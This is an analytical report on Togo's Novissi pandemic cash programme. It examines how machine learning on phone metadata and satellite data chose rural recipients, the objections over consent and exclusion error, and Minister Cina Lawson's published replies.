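# Criticisms of Togo's algorithmic aid targeting and Cina Lawson's responses

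## How Novissi decided who would be paid

Novissi, which means "solidarity" in the Ewe language, was an emergency cash programme that the government of Togo ran during the Covid-19 pandemic. Togo is a West African country of about eight million people, more than half of whom live below the international poverty line. The programme opened on 8 April 2020 and sent money to people's mobile phones. It first paid informal workers, mostly in and around the capital, Lomé. In November 2020 the government extended it to poor rural areas, where it used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to choose recipients. Critics have since objected that researchers used most subscribers' records without consent, that the method missed many poor people, and that nobody was clearly accountable for its decisions.

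Cina Lawson, the minister who ran Novissi, is a former telecoms specialist at the World Bank and Orange. She has held Togo's telecommunications and digital portfolio, under changing titles, since 2010. A decree of 8 October 2025 appointed her to her present post, according to Benin Web TV's *Togo*. Her English title is Minister of Public Service Efficiency and Digital Transformation, according to ITU's *Commissioner — H.E. Cina Lawson*. The government still promotes Novissi abroad. allAfrica's *De Lomé à Séoul, un mois d'octobre décisif pour le numérique togolais* (2026), a sponsored article about her appearance at a World Bank summit in Seoul, lists it as an example of the "Togolese method".

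*Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a discussion paper by the minister, a colleague and World Bank authors, is the fullest official account of the programme. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022), a study in *Nature*, gives the technical detail. Both papers come from people involved in the programme. Lawson's ministry ran it, the World Bank helped to fund it, and the *Nature* team evaluated a selection method that it had built.

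### The Lomé phase

Togo confirmed its first Covid-19 case on 6 March 2020, and the president declared a state of emergency on 1 April. More than 85% of the labour force worked informally, in jobs such as street vending, hairdressing and driving, and the lockdown stopped many of them from earning. The government wanted to send them cash but had no social registry, the database of households and their living conditions that many countries use to decide who qualifies for aid. The last census, from 2011, contained no data on income, and a household survey from 2018–19 covered only about 6,170 households. Building a registry would have meant sending interviewers from door to door during a pandemic.

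The government did have a voter register, updated in late 2019. It listed 3.6 million people, which the electoral commission put at 87% of adults, and each entry gave a home location and an occupation in the voter's own words. The ministry designed Novissi around this register in ten days.

An applicant dialled *855# on any mobile phone and filled in a short text menu with a name and voter card number. Fraudsters soon tried numbers copied from voter lists that still hung at polling stations, so the ministry began asking for a second code that appears only on the card itself. Software then looked up the applicant in the register. To qualify, a person had to live in an area under the state of emergency and have one of 2,328 occupations that the government classed as informal. Women received FCFA 12,250 a month (about US$22.50) and men FCFA 10,500 (about US$20), in two halves, through mobile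 money. Anyone without a mobile money account got one automatically. Lawson and colleagues say women received more because they are poorer on average, more often work informally and more often look after a household's basic needs.

This rule did not estimate how poor anyone was, so a hairdresser with a decent income could qualify while a destitute farmer outside the emergency areas could not. In the summer of 2020, after a local outbreak in the canton of Soudou, the government also tried a simpler rule that made every registered voter there eligible. About 5,800 people received payments.

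### The rural phase: choosing the cantons

Neither rule suited rural areas. In GovInsider's *How Togo is using mobile and satellite data to reach the vulnerable*, an interview from August 2021, Lawson explained that selecting people by occupation did not work where most are farmers or informal workers. Paying everybody was too expensive, since there was money for only about 57,000 of the roughly 580,000 citizens in the areas concerned, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, the research team's plain-language account from January 2021. The government therefore told the researchers to find the poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, and then the poorest people in them.

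For the first task, the team used a map that divides Togo into about 10,000 squares, each 2.4 km on a side. Surveyors had measured living standards in some of the squares. The team trained a machine learning model to predict those measurements from satellite and other data on features such as roofs, roads, night-time light and the number of cell towers, then used it to estimate living standards in the squares that no surveyor had visited. Metal roofs and good roads were associated with wealth, and certain kinds of terrain and weather with poverty. The team averaged the estimates within each canton, weighted by population, and used the averages to rank all 397 cantons.

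The two main accounts disagree about the surveys behind this map. Lawson and colleagues say it relied on Togo's own 2018–19 household survey and that the model predicted consumption. Aiken and colleagues describe a public map of relative wealth, produced by a model trained on surveys from neighbouring countries. Both say the government then selected the 100 poorest cantons, a number it chose to favour the poorest places without concentrating the money in a few regions. In April 2021 it added the next 100.

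### The rural phase: choosing the people

The second task relied on phone metadata. These are the operators' records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which tower, along with records of mobile data and mobile money use. They don't include the content of calls or messages. The idea, as the researcher Emily Aiken says in *How machine learning and new data sources can better target aid* (Cheney, 2021), is that "people who are wealthy use their phones differently than people who are ...". Wealthy people may make more international calls, for instance, or use more mobile data.

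To turn that hunch into a formula, the team needed data on both poverty and phone use for the same people. In September 2020 interviewers telephoned subscribers who, judging by their phone records, lived in the 100 cantons. They completed 8,915 usable interviews, each about 40 minutes long, with people who agreed to let the researchers match their answers to their phone records.

Forty minutes is too short to measure consumption properly. The 2018–19 survey had taken about three hours per household and covered more than 200 items of spending. The researchers instead used a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from a short list of its assets and traits, in this case 12. They fitted the test to the older survey, where it accounted for 48% of the variation in consumption, and applied it to the people they had telephoned. The phone model then predicted the result of this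 test, so the "daily consumption" that decided a rural applicant's case was an estimate of the test's own estimate.

The model's inputs were between 857 and 1,042 numerical features for each subscriber. They covered the volume and timing of calls and texts, the number and variety of contacts, movement between cell towers, and mobile money transactions.

The team connected the two sides with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. One might ask whether a subscriber makes most calls in a certain prefecture (the administrative level above the canton), and then whether the person used mobile data on more than a few days. Each path through the tree ends in a correction, upwards or downwards, to the estimated consumption. The first tree starts from the survey average. The software builds the second to reduce the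 errors that remain after the first, the third to reduce what is still left, and so on. In symbols:

score(x) = a + η [t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + tₘ(x)]

Here x is the subscriber's list of features, a is the average, each t is the correction from one tree, and η is a small number that limits the influence of any single tree. The researchers tried versions with 20 to 100 trees and values of η between 0.05 and 0.1, and kept the settings that gave the best predictions for respondents left out of the training data.

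A model like this relies on whatever patterns separated poorer from better-off respondents in one survey, not on a theory of poverty. It has no simple rule that an applicant could look up. Aiken and colleagues call eligibility "a complex function of how the subscriber uses their phone".

Much of a subscriber's score depended on location. The number and share of calls placed in each prefecture were among the strongest predictors, ahead of night-time calling, mobile data and mobile money. A model using only the location features produced scores that correlated at 0.35 with the proxy means test, against 0.41 for the full model (1 would be perfect agreement). This is partly circular, because prefecture was itself an important input to the proxy means test that the model was predicting. Still, the hundreds of other features added fairly little to knowing where somebody used the phone.

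The researchers then used the model to give a poverty score to each of the 5.83 million phone numbers active on either network between March and September 2020, so a person with two SIM cards had two scores.

The cut-off depended on the budget, which could cover 29% of registrants in the eligible cantons. In the survey, the 29th percentile of predicted consumption was US$1.25 a day. The international poverty line was US$1.90 a day, and 76% of the survey's respondents were below it according to the proxy means test. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have excluded many people who were poor by that standard.

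About 750,000 phone numbers across the country scored below the line. The ministry received these numbers without the scores or the records behind them, and loaded the list into Novissi. When somebody in a rural canton dialled *855#, the system checked their voter card, the canton where they were registered and whether their phone number was on the list. Applicants who passed all three received five instalments of FCFA 8,170 each for women and FCFA 7,000 each for men.

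### Who did what

Responsibility for the rural phase was spread over several organisations.

| Partner | Role |
|---|---|
| Lawson's ministry | Ran the Novissi platform, the call centre and the publicity; checked applicants against the list |
| University of California, Berkeley, with researchers from Northwestern and Mannheim | Obtained and analysed the phone metadata, built the poverty scores, drew up the list |
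| Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit | Joined the planning from July 2020 and supported the research |
| GiveDirectly, a US charity | Paid for the transfers and made follow-up calls to recipients |
| World Bank | Financed phone surveys, tests of the method, equipment and audit |
| Togocom and Moov, the two phone operators | Supplied the metadata, opened mobile money accounts and delivered the payments |

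The Lomé phase was instead funded by the state, with a grant from the French Development Agency. An interministerial committee under the president set the criteria for the state-funded payments. But in an annex, Lawson and colleagues describe the rural phase as "a bespoke program designed by UC Berkeley".

### How many people it paid

Published totals for Novissi range from about half a million people to more than 920,000, mainly because they end on different dates and cover different areas. The World Bank published one set of figures in April 2021, while payments were still going out. In *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers, gives a rounded 600,000 urban workers and US$22 million for April to September 2020. The more exact counts can be reconciled as follows.

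| Period | Area | People paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2020 | Greater Lomé | about 510,000 | Aiken and colleagues |
| To September 2020 | Greater Lomé, Tchaoudjo and Soudou | 572,852 | World Bank |
| To March 2021 | All areas of the Lomé phase | 819,972 | Lawson and colleagues |
| November 2020 to March 2021 | 100 poorest cantons | 57,000 | World Bank |
| November 2020 to August 2021 | 200 poorest cantons | 138,531 | Lawson and colleagues |

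The jump from 572,852 to 819,972 appears to come from later payments in other emergency areas, several of them in the far north, so "Lomé phase" describes its last months only loosely. Spending was US$23.9 million in the Lomé phase and US$10 million in the rural phase, which matches the official total of US$34 million. The recipients in the two phases add up to 958,503, but the official total by August 2021 is "over 920,000". Lawson and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possibility is that some people received money in both phases and were counted once in the official total. On either figure, machine learning selected only about one recipient in seven.

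### Lawson's case for the method

In public statements in 2021, Lawson defended the method mainly as a way to spend scarce money well. She told GovInsider that identifying the poorest cantons and people was critical so that "the limited funds available went to people who were really in need". According to Cheney's report on a Berkeley event that November, Lawson said governments have difficulty running such programmes because they lack reliable data, and she urged other governments to consider using big data to target aid.

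In their paper, Lawson and colleagues call Novissi "the only feasible alternative at the time for a lightning response" and warn that registering people in person could have put many lives at risk. They also accept that the occupation rule used in the Lomé phase would not have reached the poorest households in the rest of the country.

Speed and safety are good reasons to register and pay people by phone, but the Lomé phase had already done both without a poverty score. The rural phase also took longer to set up, with about four months between the first planning meeting with Innovations for Poverty Action and GiveDirectly and the launch on 2 November 2020. The government could have paid everyone in a smaller number of poor cantons just as remotely, as it had in Soudou, and it considered doing so. The case for using phone metadata therefore depends on Lawson's argument about scarce money and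 on whether the scores identified the poorest people better than a simpler rule would have.

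## The use of phone records without subscribers' consent

To score the rural poor, the researchers used phone records from the whole country. Togocom and Moov gave them the records of every number active on their networks, and most subscribers never agreed to this. The objection to using the records without consent doesn't depend on anyone having misused them, and it would stand even if the scores had been perfectly accurate.

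### What the operators handed over

The phone metadata included both parties' numbers, the time and the cell tower for every call and text, as well as each subscriber's data use. The mobile money records included the time, amount and type of each transaction (deposit, withdrawal, bill payment or transfer) and, for transfers, who sent money to whom. Aiken and colleagues used the mobile money records to calculate each subscriber's balance before and after transactions.

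The records contained no names or addresses. They gave only the location of the cell tower, and only when somebody used the phone. But seven months of such records are enough to estimate where someone lives. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) lists political affiliation and sexual preferences among the things analysts can infer from such location trails.

### Who agreed to what

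The 8,915 survey respondents had agreed to have their phone records matched with their answers, but the model scored 5.83 million phone numbers, about 650 times as many.

The team also used people's records before asking them anything, because it drew the survey sample from the operators' logs. Lawson and colleagues say it sorted the numbers by likely home area, expected wealth, phone spending and the predicted chance that the user had already registered for Novissi. About 35% of the numbers drawn led to a completed interview. To correct for nonresponse, the team used phone records to predict how likely each subscriber was to respond. That calculation requires data on people who didn't respond, so it presumably used the records of some who had refused.

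Older records raise a separate consent problem. Besides those for March to September 2020, the operators supplied records for October to December 2018 and April to June 2019, each set covering more than 4.8 million numbers. The researchers matched these to 4,171 households from the government's 2018–19 survey, which had asked for a phone number so that interviewers could get back in touch. In their statement on consent, Aiken and colleagues cover the 2020 phone survey but don't mention the earlier one. They used the older match to simulate a hypothetical nationwide programme, which was a useful test of the method but didn't determine who got paid during the pandemic.

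According to Lawson and colleagues, applicants who dialled *855# consented to share their voter card number, the second code on the card and their last name "for the purposes of the NOVISSI program". Innovations for Poverty Action describes this as consent to use their data for "program administration". Neither account mentions phone records. The consent also came too late, because the researchers had already scored everyone. Some people may have applied only because a low score had put them on the list to be invited by text message. Even if the consent did extend to phone records, it could cover only those who registered, about 520,000 people in the whole rural phase.

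Digital rights groups do not appear to have campaigned against Novissi by name. The consent objection comes mostly from scholars who write about phone metadata in general. Kahn and colleagues draw on one of them, Linnet Taylor, who warned in 2016 of "function creep", in which a government or company obtains phone data for a good purpose and later uses them for another, such as finding dissidents or stopping migrants. Taylor's warning is not evidence that this happened in Togo. Kahn and colleagues also cite Taylor for the point that local laws and university ethics boards often don't require subscribers' consent. If so, a board's approval doesn't settle whether the researchers should have asked for consent.

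### Codes in place of phone numbers

The researchers replaced each phone number with a code before analysing the records, kept the data on secure university servers and limited access under a plan that Berkeley's ethics committee had approved. Neither GiveDirectly nor the ministry ever received the records.

Lawson and colleagues describe the records as "anonymized". Aiken and colleagues use the more accurate term "pseudonymised". It is more accurate because the records reached the researchers with the phone numbers still in them, and the team had to match codes back to numbers to draw up the eligibility list.

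Replacing a phone number with a code leaves the subscriber's pattern of use visible. Suppose a neighbour knows that a trader made a call from a particular market on Monday morning and another from her village that night. If only one code in the data fits both calls, the neighbour can pick out her records and see seven months of her other calls, journeys and payments. Aiken and colleagues concede that people with access to pseudonymised data can often identify some of the subscribers.

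Aiken and colleagues point to differential privacy as a remedy and present it as promising research. It adds a measured amount of random noise to the results of an analysis, so that they would look almost the same with or without any one person's records. This makes the results less accurate, but someone who studies them can learn very little about an individual. Differential privacy could protect the people whose data trained the model, but it is poorly suited to deciding who receives aid, because a decision about one applicant has to depend on that applicant's own records.

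Officials could also see from the list of eligible numbers whom the model had judged poor, so the ministry's lack of access to the phone records protected people less than it might seem. Most people on the list never received a payment, so the government had this information about them and gave them nothing in return.

### What people in rural Togo thought

Only Kahn and colleagues have asked rural Togolese about this in any depth. Two of the five researchers, Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, also built the Novissi scores. Between January 2021 and April 2023, the team interviewed 124 people in villages, 32 of them specifically about privacy.

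The researchers needed three attempts to find questions that worked. In the first round, 16 people interviewed by phone could talk at length about Novissi but struggled with questions about metadata. Some assumed that the phone operators recorded what callers said. The researchers then made laminated picture cards showing mobile money, calls, texts and location, with drawings of basic phones and the map of Togo that schools use. In a second round, with 20 people in two villages, the cards made the records clear, but many people couldn't imagine what anyone would do with such records.

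The main round took place in three villages in early 2023, in local languages with Togolese interpreters. All 32 people in the privacy group answered open questions about what they would want to keep from others. Fifteen also discussed phone metadata using the cards, and 13 of those responded to four short stories about how the government might use the data. Fifteen of the 32 had received Novissi money, 13 had registered but received none, and four had never registered. Most of the group were farmers, and none had gone beyond middle school.

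They worried mostly about people they knew. Of the 15 who discussed metadata, 11 feared losing control of their money if a spouse saw the records, six feared jealousy and four feared shame. Several connected jealousy with witchcraft. One man said his wife could tell from his mobile money transfers that he was unfaithful, but not from his call records, since she couldn't know what the calls were about. A woman who once had no food for her family for three days had told only her brother-in-law, yet she said, "I won't be ashamed if the government knows about it", since the government was far away and might help.

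One man of 60 disagreed. He thought a phone put its owner under somebody else's control, and said that "he who has a phone has nowhere to hide".

All 13 people accepted the government's use of phone records in two of the four stories, where the purpose was to give money to the poor or to avoid ringing people during worship. They rejected it in the other two, where the purpose was to force the poor to work or to punish people who didn't practise a religion. Ten of them also doubted that the records would lead to correct conclusions. One woman pointed out that the money in somebody's account may belong to someone else.

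This supports Lawson's side. People who understood what the records contained did not object to a government using them to find the poor, which is what Novissi did. But the study is weaker evidence on consent. None of the stories dealt with whether the government should ask first, and each one stated whether the outcome would be good or bad, which a subscriber in 2020 could not have known. Participants often thought, at least at first, that the interviewers worked for Novissi, and Kahn and colleagues accept that this may have encouraged participants to see the government as a source of help. Many interviews also took place in public, where criticising the government may be harder.

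The failed first round of interviews counts against the programme. The interviews began about two months after the rural phase opened, and people who could describe Novissi in detail still didn't know what their phone operators recorded. A consent screen on a basic phone would not have explained this to them, and the programme had ruled out meeting people face to face, where someone could have explained it with picture cards.

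The study also exposes a risk that the programme's safeguards, which kept phone records from the government, didn't address. Most villagers wanted to keep their finances from the people at home, but Novissi told people by text message that they had qualified. About 22% of SIM cards in Togo are shared, according to Lawson and colleagues, and a husband or wife could read that message on a shared phone.

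### The law in 2020

Togo had adopted a data protection law a year before the rural phase. *Loi n° 2019-014 relative à la protection des données à caractère personnel* (Journal officiel de la République togolaise, 2019) includes in personal data any information about a person who can be identified even indirectly, for instance through an identification number. The law therefore probably still covered the phone records after codes replaced the phone numbers.

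Consent is generally required and must be express, specific and informed. Article 14 allows exceptions, including for processing necessary for a public-interest task or to protect the interests of the person concerned. Emergency aid is surely a public-interest task, so this looks like the best legal argument for using the records without consent, although Lawson and colleagues don't make it. Its weak point is that the task must belong to the organisation that controls the data or the one that receives them. Here phone companies controlled the records and an American university received them. The ministry, which clearly had such a task, deliberately stayed out of the exchange.

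Other provisions are harder to get around. Article 8 requires prior authorisation from a supervisory authority, the IPDCP, for linking separate files and for processing in the public interest, including for scientific purposes. Article 16 forbids later uses of data that are incompatible with the purpose for which an organisation collected it, and operators keep call records to run their networks and bill customers. The law also limits sending data abroad, which would apply if the university's servers were in the United States, as seems likely. Awesso (2020), in *Brève analyse de la loi togolaise relative à la protection des données*, explains that the sender must first inform the authority and that the destination must protect the data adequately. Where it doesn't, the law allows one-off transfers only if they are not "massive" and the person concerned has expressly agreed. Awesso notes that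 the law leaves "massive" undefined, but the records of 5.8 million numbers would presumably count.

In 2020 Togo had no working data protection authority to inform, so nobody could have obtained the authorisation that article 8 demands, and subscribers who objected had no regulator to complain to. Data Protection Africa's *Togolese Republic*, an undated summary of the law, notes that the government had yet to set up the authority, known as the IPDCP. The IPDCP launched its activities only on 28 March 2025, a few months after becoming operational, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *Togo/ Digital* (2025).

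The researchers did not have subscribers' consent, but they had a non-disclosure agreement and a data use agreement between Berkeley and each operator. Lawson and colleagues cite no provision of the data law. They say that emergency measures made it easier to share the voter list, but don't say the same of the phone records. No court or regulator appears to have examined whether the transfer was legal.

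A second Novissi would be subject to a working regulator, the IPDCP. Togo First's *Togo adds video surveillance registration to public services platform* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the IPDCP began requiring individuals, businesses and government agencies to register their surveillance cameras.

### Lawson's reply and the end of the emergency

Lawson's fullest answer is in the 2023 paper, which she co-wrote. It relies partly on the safeguards and partly on the emergency. The operators gave access to the records for selected periods, "on an exceptional basis due to the pandemic".

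Lawson and her co-authors also concede in the paper that subscribers "do not necessarily intend for their phone usage to be a proxy" for their economic status. They call the risks of using private consumer data "profound" and say that future programmes should consider letting people opt in or out. Lawson has sounded less cautious in public. At the Berkeley event in November 2021 she praised the "innovative, high-tech methods" of the rural phase, and in Cheney's report Aiken, rather than Lawson, listed data privacy among the challenges. Lawson does not appear to have answered the consent objection anywhere else.

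Under international law, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, a government may override parts of the right to privacy in a crisis, including informed consent, if doing so is necessary for a legitimate purpose and proportionate to it.

The programme could have used phone records only with consent, even though nobody could have asked all 5.8 million people for permission in the autumn of 2020. The team could have trained the model on the survey respondents, who had agreed, added a question about phone records to the *855# menu, and scored only the applicants who said yes. The programme would probably have been slower and had fewer applicants. Applicants might have waited longer for an answer, the programme could not have sent invitations to people with low scores, and the menu was already so awkward that 28% of those who tried to register never succeeded.

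The team could also have scored fewer people. The 100 cantons had roughly 580,000 citizens, about a tenth as many as the phone numbers scored. But the researchers could only guess from phone records who lived there, and 32% of the survey respondents, chosen because they seemed to live in those cantons, turned out to live elsewhere. Scoring only the apparent residents would have excluded some real ones. On balance, the emergency is a fairly strong justification for using the 2020 records, but a much weaker one for using those from 2018 and 2019, which served research on a hypothetical programme.

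The argument for exceptional access to phone records cannot justify making the method permanent, because the method needs a steady supply of new records. Aiken and colleagues found that precision fell by 10–14% when the model or the phone data were about 18 months out of date. A government that kept using phone scores would have to request records from the operators repeatedly, so access could hardly remain exceptional.

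Lawson and her co-authors accept that there is still no lasting arrangement, and they suggest data trusts, which manage data on a community's behalf. Kahn and colleagues warn that some versions of this idea could give the records to a village elder, the sort of person villagers most wanted to hide them from. The researchers recommend local control combined with strict limits on who may see the data, for what purpose and for how long. Neither Lawson and colleagues nor Innovations for Poverty Action gives a date for deleting the Novissi records.

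## Poor people the system missed

The case for using so many people's phone records depends partly on how many poor people the scores found. The model missed slightly more than half of the poorest phone users. Other poor people never received a score because they had no phone, didn't apply or couldn't complete the menu. Aiken and colleagues, who built the system, identified six barriers that could keep a poor adult from getting a payment and estimated how many people got past each.

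### Six barriers to a payment

Applicants needed a voter card, but the share of adults who had one is uncertain because estimates of Togo's adult population differ. The national statistics agency's estimate of 3.7 million adults implies that 98% had a card, while the United Nations' estimate of 4.4 million implies 83%.

Applicants also needed a SIM card and access to a phone. In the 2018–19 household survey, 65% of people owned a phone and 85% lived in a household that had one. In rural areas, the figures were 50% and 77%. The researchers' range for this barrier, 50–85%, runs from the rural ownership figure to the national household figure, so its upper end is generous for a rural programme.

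Having a phone was not enough to qualify, because a number got a poverty score only if somebody had called or texted from it between March and September 2020. About 27% of the numbers registered in November and December had no such history. The researchers suspect that some applicants had bought a new SIM card to apply and that others had used a spare one.

About 245,000 people tried to register, or 46% of the 529,000 registered voters in the 100 cantons. The share falls to 40% if attempts that probably came from outside the cantons are excluded, and a separate estimate for people below the poverty cut-off is 35%. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then selected 47% of the poorest.

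Suppose that 1,000 poor adults meet these barriers one after another, and that getting past one has no bearing on getting past the next.

| Barrier | Share who pass | People left, low estimate | People left, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter card | 83–98% | 830 | 980 |
| Phone and SIM card | 50–85% | 415 | 833 |
| Recent phone use | 72–97% | 299 | 808 |
| Trying to register | 35–46% | 105 | 372 |
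| Completing registration | 72% | 75 | 268 |
| Selection by the model | 47% | 35 | 126 |

By this calculation, between about 35 and 125 of the 1,000 would receive money. The true number is almost certainly higher, because the barriers overlap. Somebody without a phone may well lack a voter card too, but can only be excluded once. The 46% is also a share of all registered voters, including those who couldn't apply because they had no phone, so the multiplication removes these people twice.

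Aiken, Bellue and colleagues correct for some of this in *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance* (2021), the working-paper version of the *Nature* study. They followed the poorest 29% of the people in their 2020 phone survey through the later steps. Of every 1,000, 998 had a voter card, 604 tried to register, 475 succeeded and 288 had a score low enough to qualify.

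That is far better than 35 to 125, but the calculation starts with people who already used a phone. If only half of poor rural adults had one, the 288 would fall to about 144 in every 1,000 poor adults. If everyone in a household with a phone could have applied, it would be about 222. These figures are rough because phone ownership had probably risen since 2018–19, but poor people are less likely than others to own a phone.

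The model also did better among poor people who completed registration, selecting 61% of them. The researchers suggest that the poor people who registered tended to be those with low scores. The text invitations to people with low scores may have contributed to this.

### What the 53% error rate measures

The model's 53% exclusion error comes from the same phone survey, so it covers only phone subscribers and doesn't count destitute people without phones.

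If there were 1,000 phone users in the poorest cantons and enough money to pay 290 of them, a perfect method would pay the 290 poorest. The model would select about 136 of these and miss 154, whose places would go to people who were better off. A lottery would select about 87 of the 290 poorest.

The people the model selected by mistake were not rich. By the researchers' measure, 87% of those it selected lived on less than US$1.90 a day. But poverty was so common in these cantons that 73% of people chosen by lottery would also have been below that line.

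The researchers used a proxy means test to identify who was poor, so the 53% is the rate at which two estimates of poverty disagreed. The test also predicted consumption less well in rural areas, where a version that the team built for rural households explained only 17% of the variation, compared with 48% for the national version. Nobody measured what rural applicants consumed, so the real exclusion error could be higher or lower. The team had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but postponed it indefinitely when Covid-19 cases rose again.

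### Other ways of choosing

Aiken and colleagues compared how well the phone model and other selection methods found the poorest 29% of people. They checked each method against the proxy means test for the rural phase, and against the consumption that interviewers had recorded in 2018–19 for a hypothetical nationwide programme.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural phase | Exclusion error, nationwide simulation |
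|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers first, as in the Lomé phase | 78% | 76% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Poverty probability index (ten household questions) | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

"Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid" claims that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with the geographic options that the government considered. These are relative changes. Compared with paying whole cantons, the model reduced the error in the rural phase from 67% to 53%, a drop of 14 percentage points, or 21%. In the nationwide simulation, the error fell from 52% to 50%, a drop of 2 percentage points, or 4%.

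Only the rural figures describe a programme that existed. For that programme, the prefecture rule was more accurate than the canton rule, and the model's error was 53% compared with the prefecture rule's 61%, a relative reduction of 13%. Among the 1,000 phone users above, the model would reach about 23 more of the poorest than the prefecture rule and about 40 more than the canton rule. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, gives the reduction for the rural programme as 4–21%, but the correct range is 13–21%.

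The farm-worker rule did slightly better than the phone model in the nationwide simulation and was only six points worse in the rural phase. The government did not consider it, but it was feasible because the voter register already listed occupations. Lawson and colleagues say that rural occupations varied too little to be useful. They did vary little. Since 41% of the phone survey's respondents worked in agriculture, the budget would have run out before all farm workers received money, and the programme would have had to choose among them by lottery. Still, it could have selected people without anyone's phone records, for a loss of six points in the rural phase.

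Methods that need a social registry did better in the nationwide simulation. The phone model's error of 50% was 9% higher than the asset index's and 35% higher than the proxy means test's. The 35% figure overstates the proxy means test's advantage, because the researchers built and tested it on the same survey, and such tests become less accurate as they age. Togo had no social registry, so it could not have used either method.

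Phone models also become less accurate as their data ages. On a subset of about 7,000 survey respondents, the up-to-date model identified 51% of the poorest. That fell to 46% when the researchers trained it on survey data about 18 months old, and to 44% when the phone records were that old too. The prefecture rule identified 43%, so a government that reused old scores would lose nearly all of their advantage over that rule. Old records also left out the 21% of phone numbers that had not been on the network in 2019.

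### Women and the fairness audit

In rural Togo, 71% of men and 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–19. Women made up 23% of respondents to the phone survey used to train the model.

Aiken and colleagues tested whether the phone model put particular groups at a disadvantage, including women, ethnic and religious groups, older people and people with disabilities. Their first test subtracts the share of a group that is poor from the share that the model selects. If 30% of widows were among the poorest but the model selected only 25% of widows, the result would be minus five points. The second test compares each person's rank in the model with their true rank, which shows whether the model regularly ranks members of a group as richer than they are.

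The researchers found small differences but no systematic disadvantage for women or for any ethnic group, religion or age group. The geographic rules produced the largest gaps between groups. But the audit covered only the 4,171 of the 6,171 surveyed households that the team could match to phone records. Households that gave no phone number consumed US$1.75 per person a day on average, compared with US$2.56 for those that gave one. The audit therefore excluded many of the people most likely to miss out on a payment.

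The audit also recorded only the sex of the household head. A married woman in a household headed by her husband therefore did not count as a woman, although she is the kind of person who might not have her own phone. The audited model, which the team had trained on the 2018–19 survey, was not the one that decided rural payments. The researchers did not check for differences by region, and *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) notes that the performance of models using Togo's phone data varies by region.

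Lawson and colleagues go too far when they write that "several tests confirm the fairness of the phone-based algorithm". They also state that 63% of Novissi's recipients were women, but by their own breakdown that was the share only in the Lomé phase, which used no phone scores. The share was 52% in the rural phase and about 61% overall.

Even 52% is surprisingly high given how few rural women owned a phone. One possible reason is that women received larger payments, so a family with one SIM card got more money by registering the wife's voter card on it. If that happened often, the model scored many women on their husbands' calls, and money in the women's names arrived on phones their husbands controlled.

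### The ministry's reply

Lawson does not appear to have discussed the exclusion figures in interviews. Her reply is in the 2023 paper that she co-signed.

Lawson and colleagues stress that household access to phones is 85%, and say that people without a phone often put their own SIM card into a relative's or friend's phone. Their figure of 22% for shared SIM cards comes from *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock, 2021), which counted a card as shared if somebody called or texted from it in more than one SIM slot within a month. Aiken and colleagues consider this a likely underestimate, and found that sharing was most common among women, young people and people in rural areas.

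This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that only phone owners could apply. But each SIM card could register only one voter card, so a household with four adults and one SIM card could make only one application. A second SIM card would have helped only if someone had been using it before October. The household figure therefore overstates how many individuals could apply, and even that figure is only 77% in rural areas.

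Aiken and colleagues argue in the working paper that people without phones would have missed out under any selection rule, because Novissi paid through mobile money. They add that phone scoring introduced only one further requirement, earlier phone use. That is correct as a comparison of selection rules, though the added requirement may have excluded as many as 27% of those who registered. Their argument also doesn't justify the decision to pay only by phone.

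Lawson and colleagues accept that the program's design may have excluded people without phones, people who couldn't read the menu, foreign residents, and people who had recently moved into an eligible canton. They argue that failing to respond to a historic crisis would have been worse, given the danger of registering people in person.

The argument is persuasive for April 2020, when the choice was between a phone programme and a long delay, but weaker for November. By then the government had had seven months to add a second route for people without phones, and the programme was already using field teams and community leaders to advertise the rural phase. Those teams and leaders could perhaps also have listed people without phones. The danger had not passed, as the postponement of the researchers' survey shows, and every extra recipient would have needed funding. But adding a small in-person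 route would not have required the government to give up the digital one. Lawson and her co-authors propose something similar for the future, an "all-doors-open approach", and concede that nobody has yet measured how many people were excluded because they had no phone.

Their last argument is that no better method was feasible in 2020. Their supporting chart compares the phone model in the rural phase with the canton rule and the Lomé phase's occupation rule, but omits the prefecture and farm-worker rules, which were both stronger. The phone model still beats these two rules, so the claim holds for choosing among people with phones, but the lead is six to eight points instead of the 14 or more shown in the chart.

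Togo also had an in-person cash programme in rural areas, which combined a proxy means test with community checks. It switched to mobile money when the pandemic began, and 60% of its recipients were women. With only 40,309 recipients, it could have supplemented Novissi but not replaced it. Lawson and colleagues say that the coverage of Togo's existing programmes was too limited to respond to the shock.

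### Evidence since the programme ended

In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) used the same tests in Togo, Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire and Malawi to measure how well phone records predict poverty. Their predictions had correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 with household wealth and 0.04 to 0.54 with consumption. Short-term conditions such as food insecurity were hard to predict. Models did 20–70% better on national samples than on purely urban or rural ones.

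The rural phase was a difficult case for the method. In Togo's own data from 2018–19, the correlation between predicted and actual consumption was also weaker in rural areas (0.31) than nationwide (0.46). The method's weakness with short-term conditions matters more for an emergency programme. A model trained on household assets could rate a trader as comfortable if she had lost her income in the lockdown but still had her motorcycle. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

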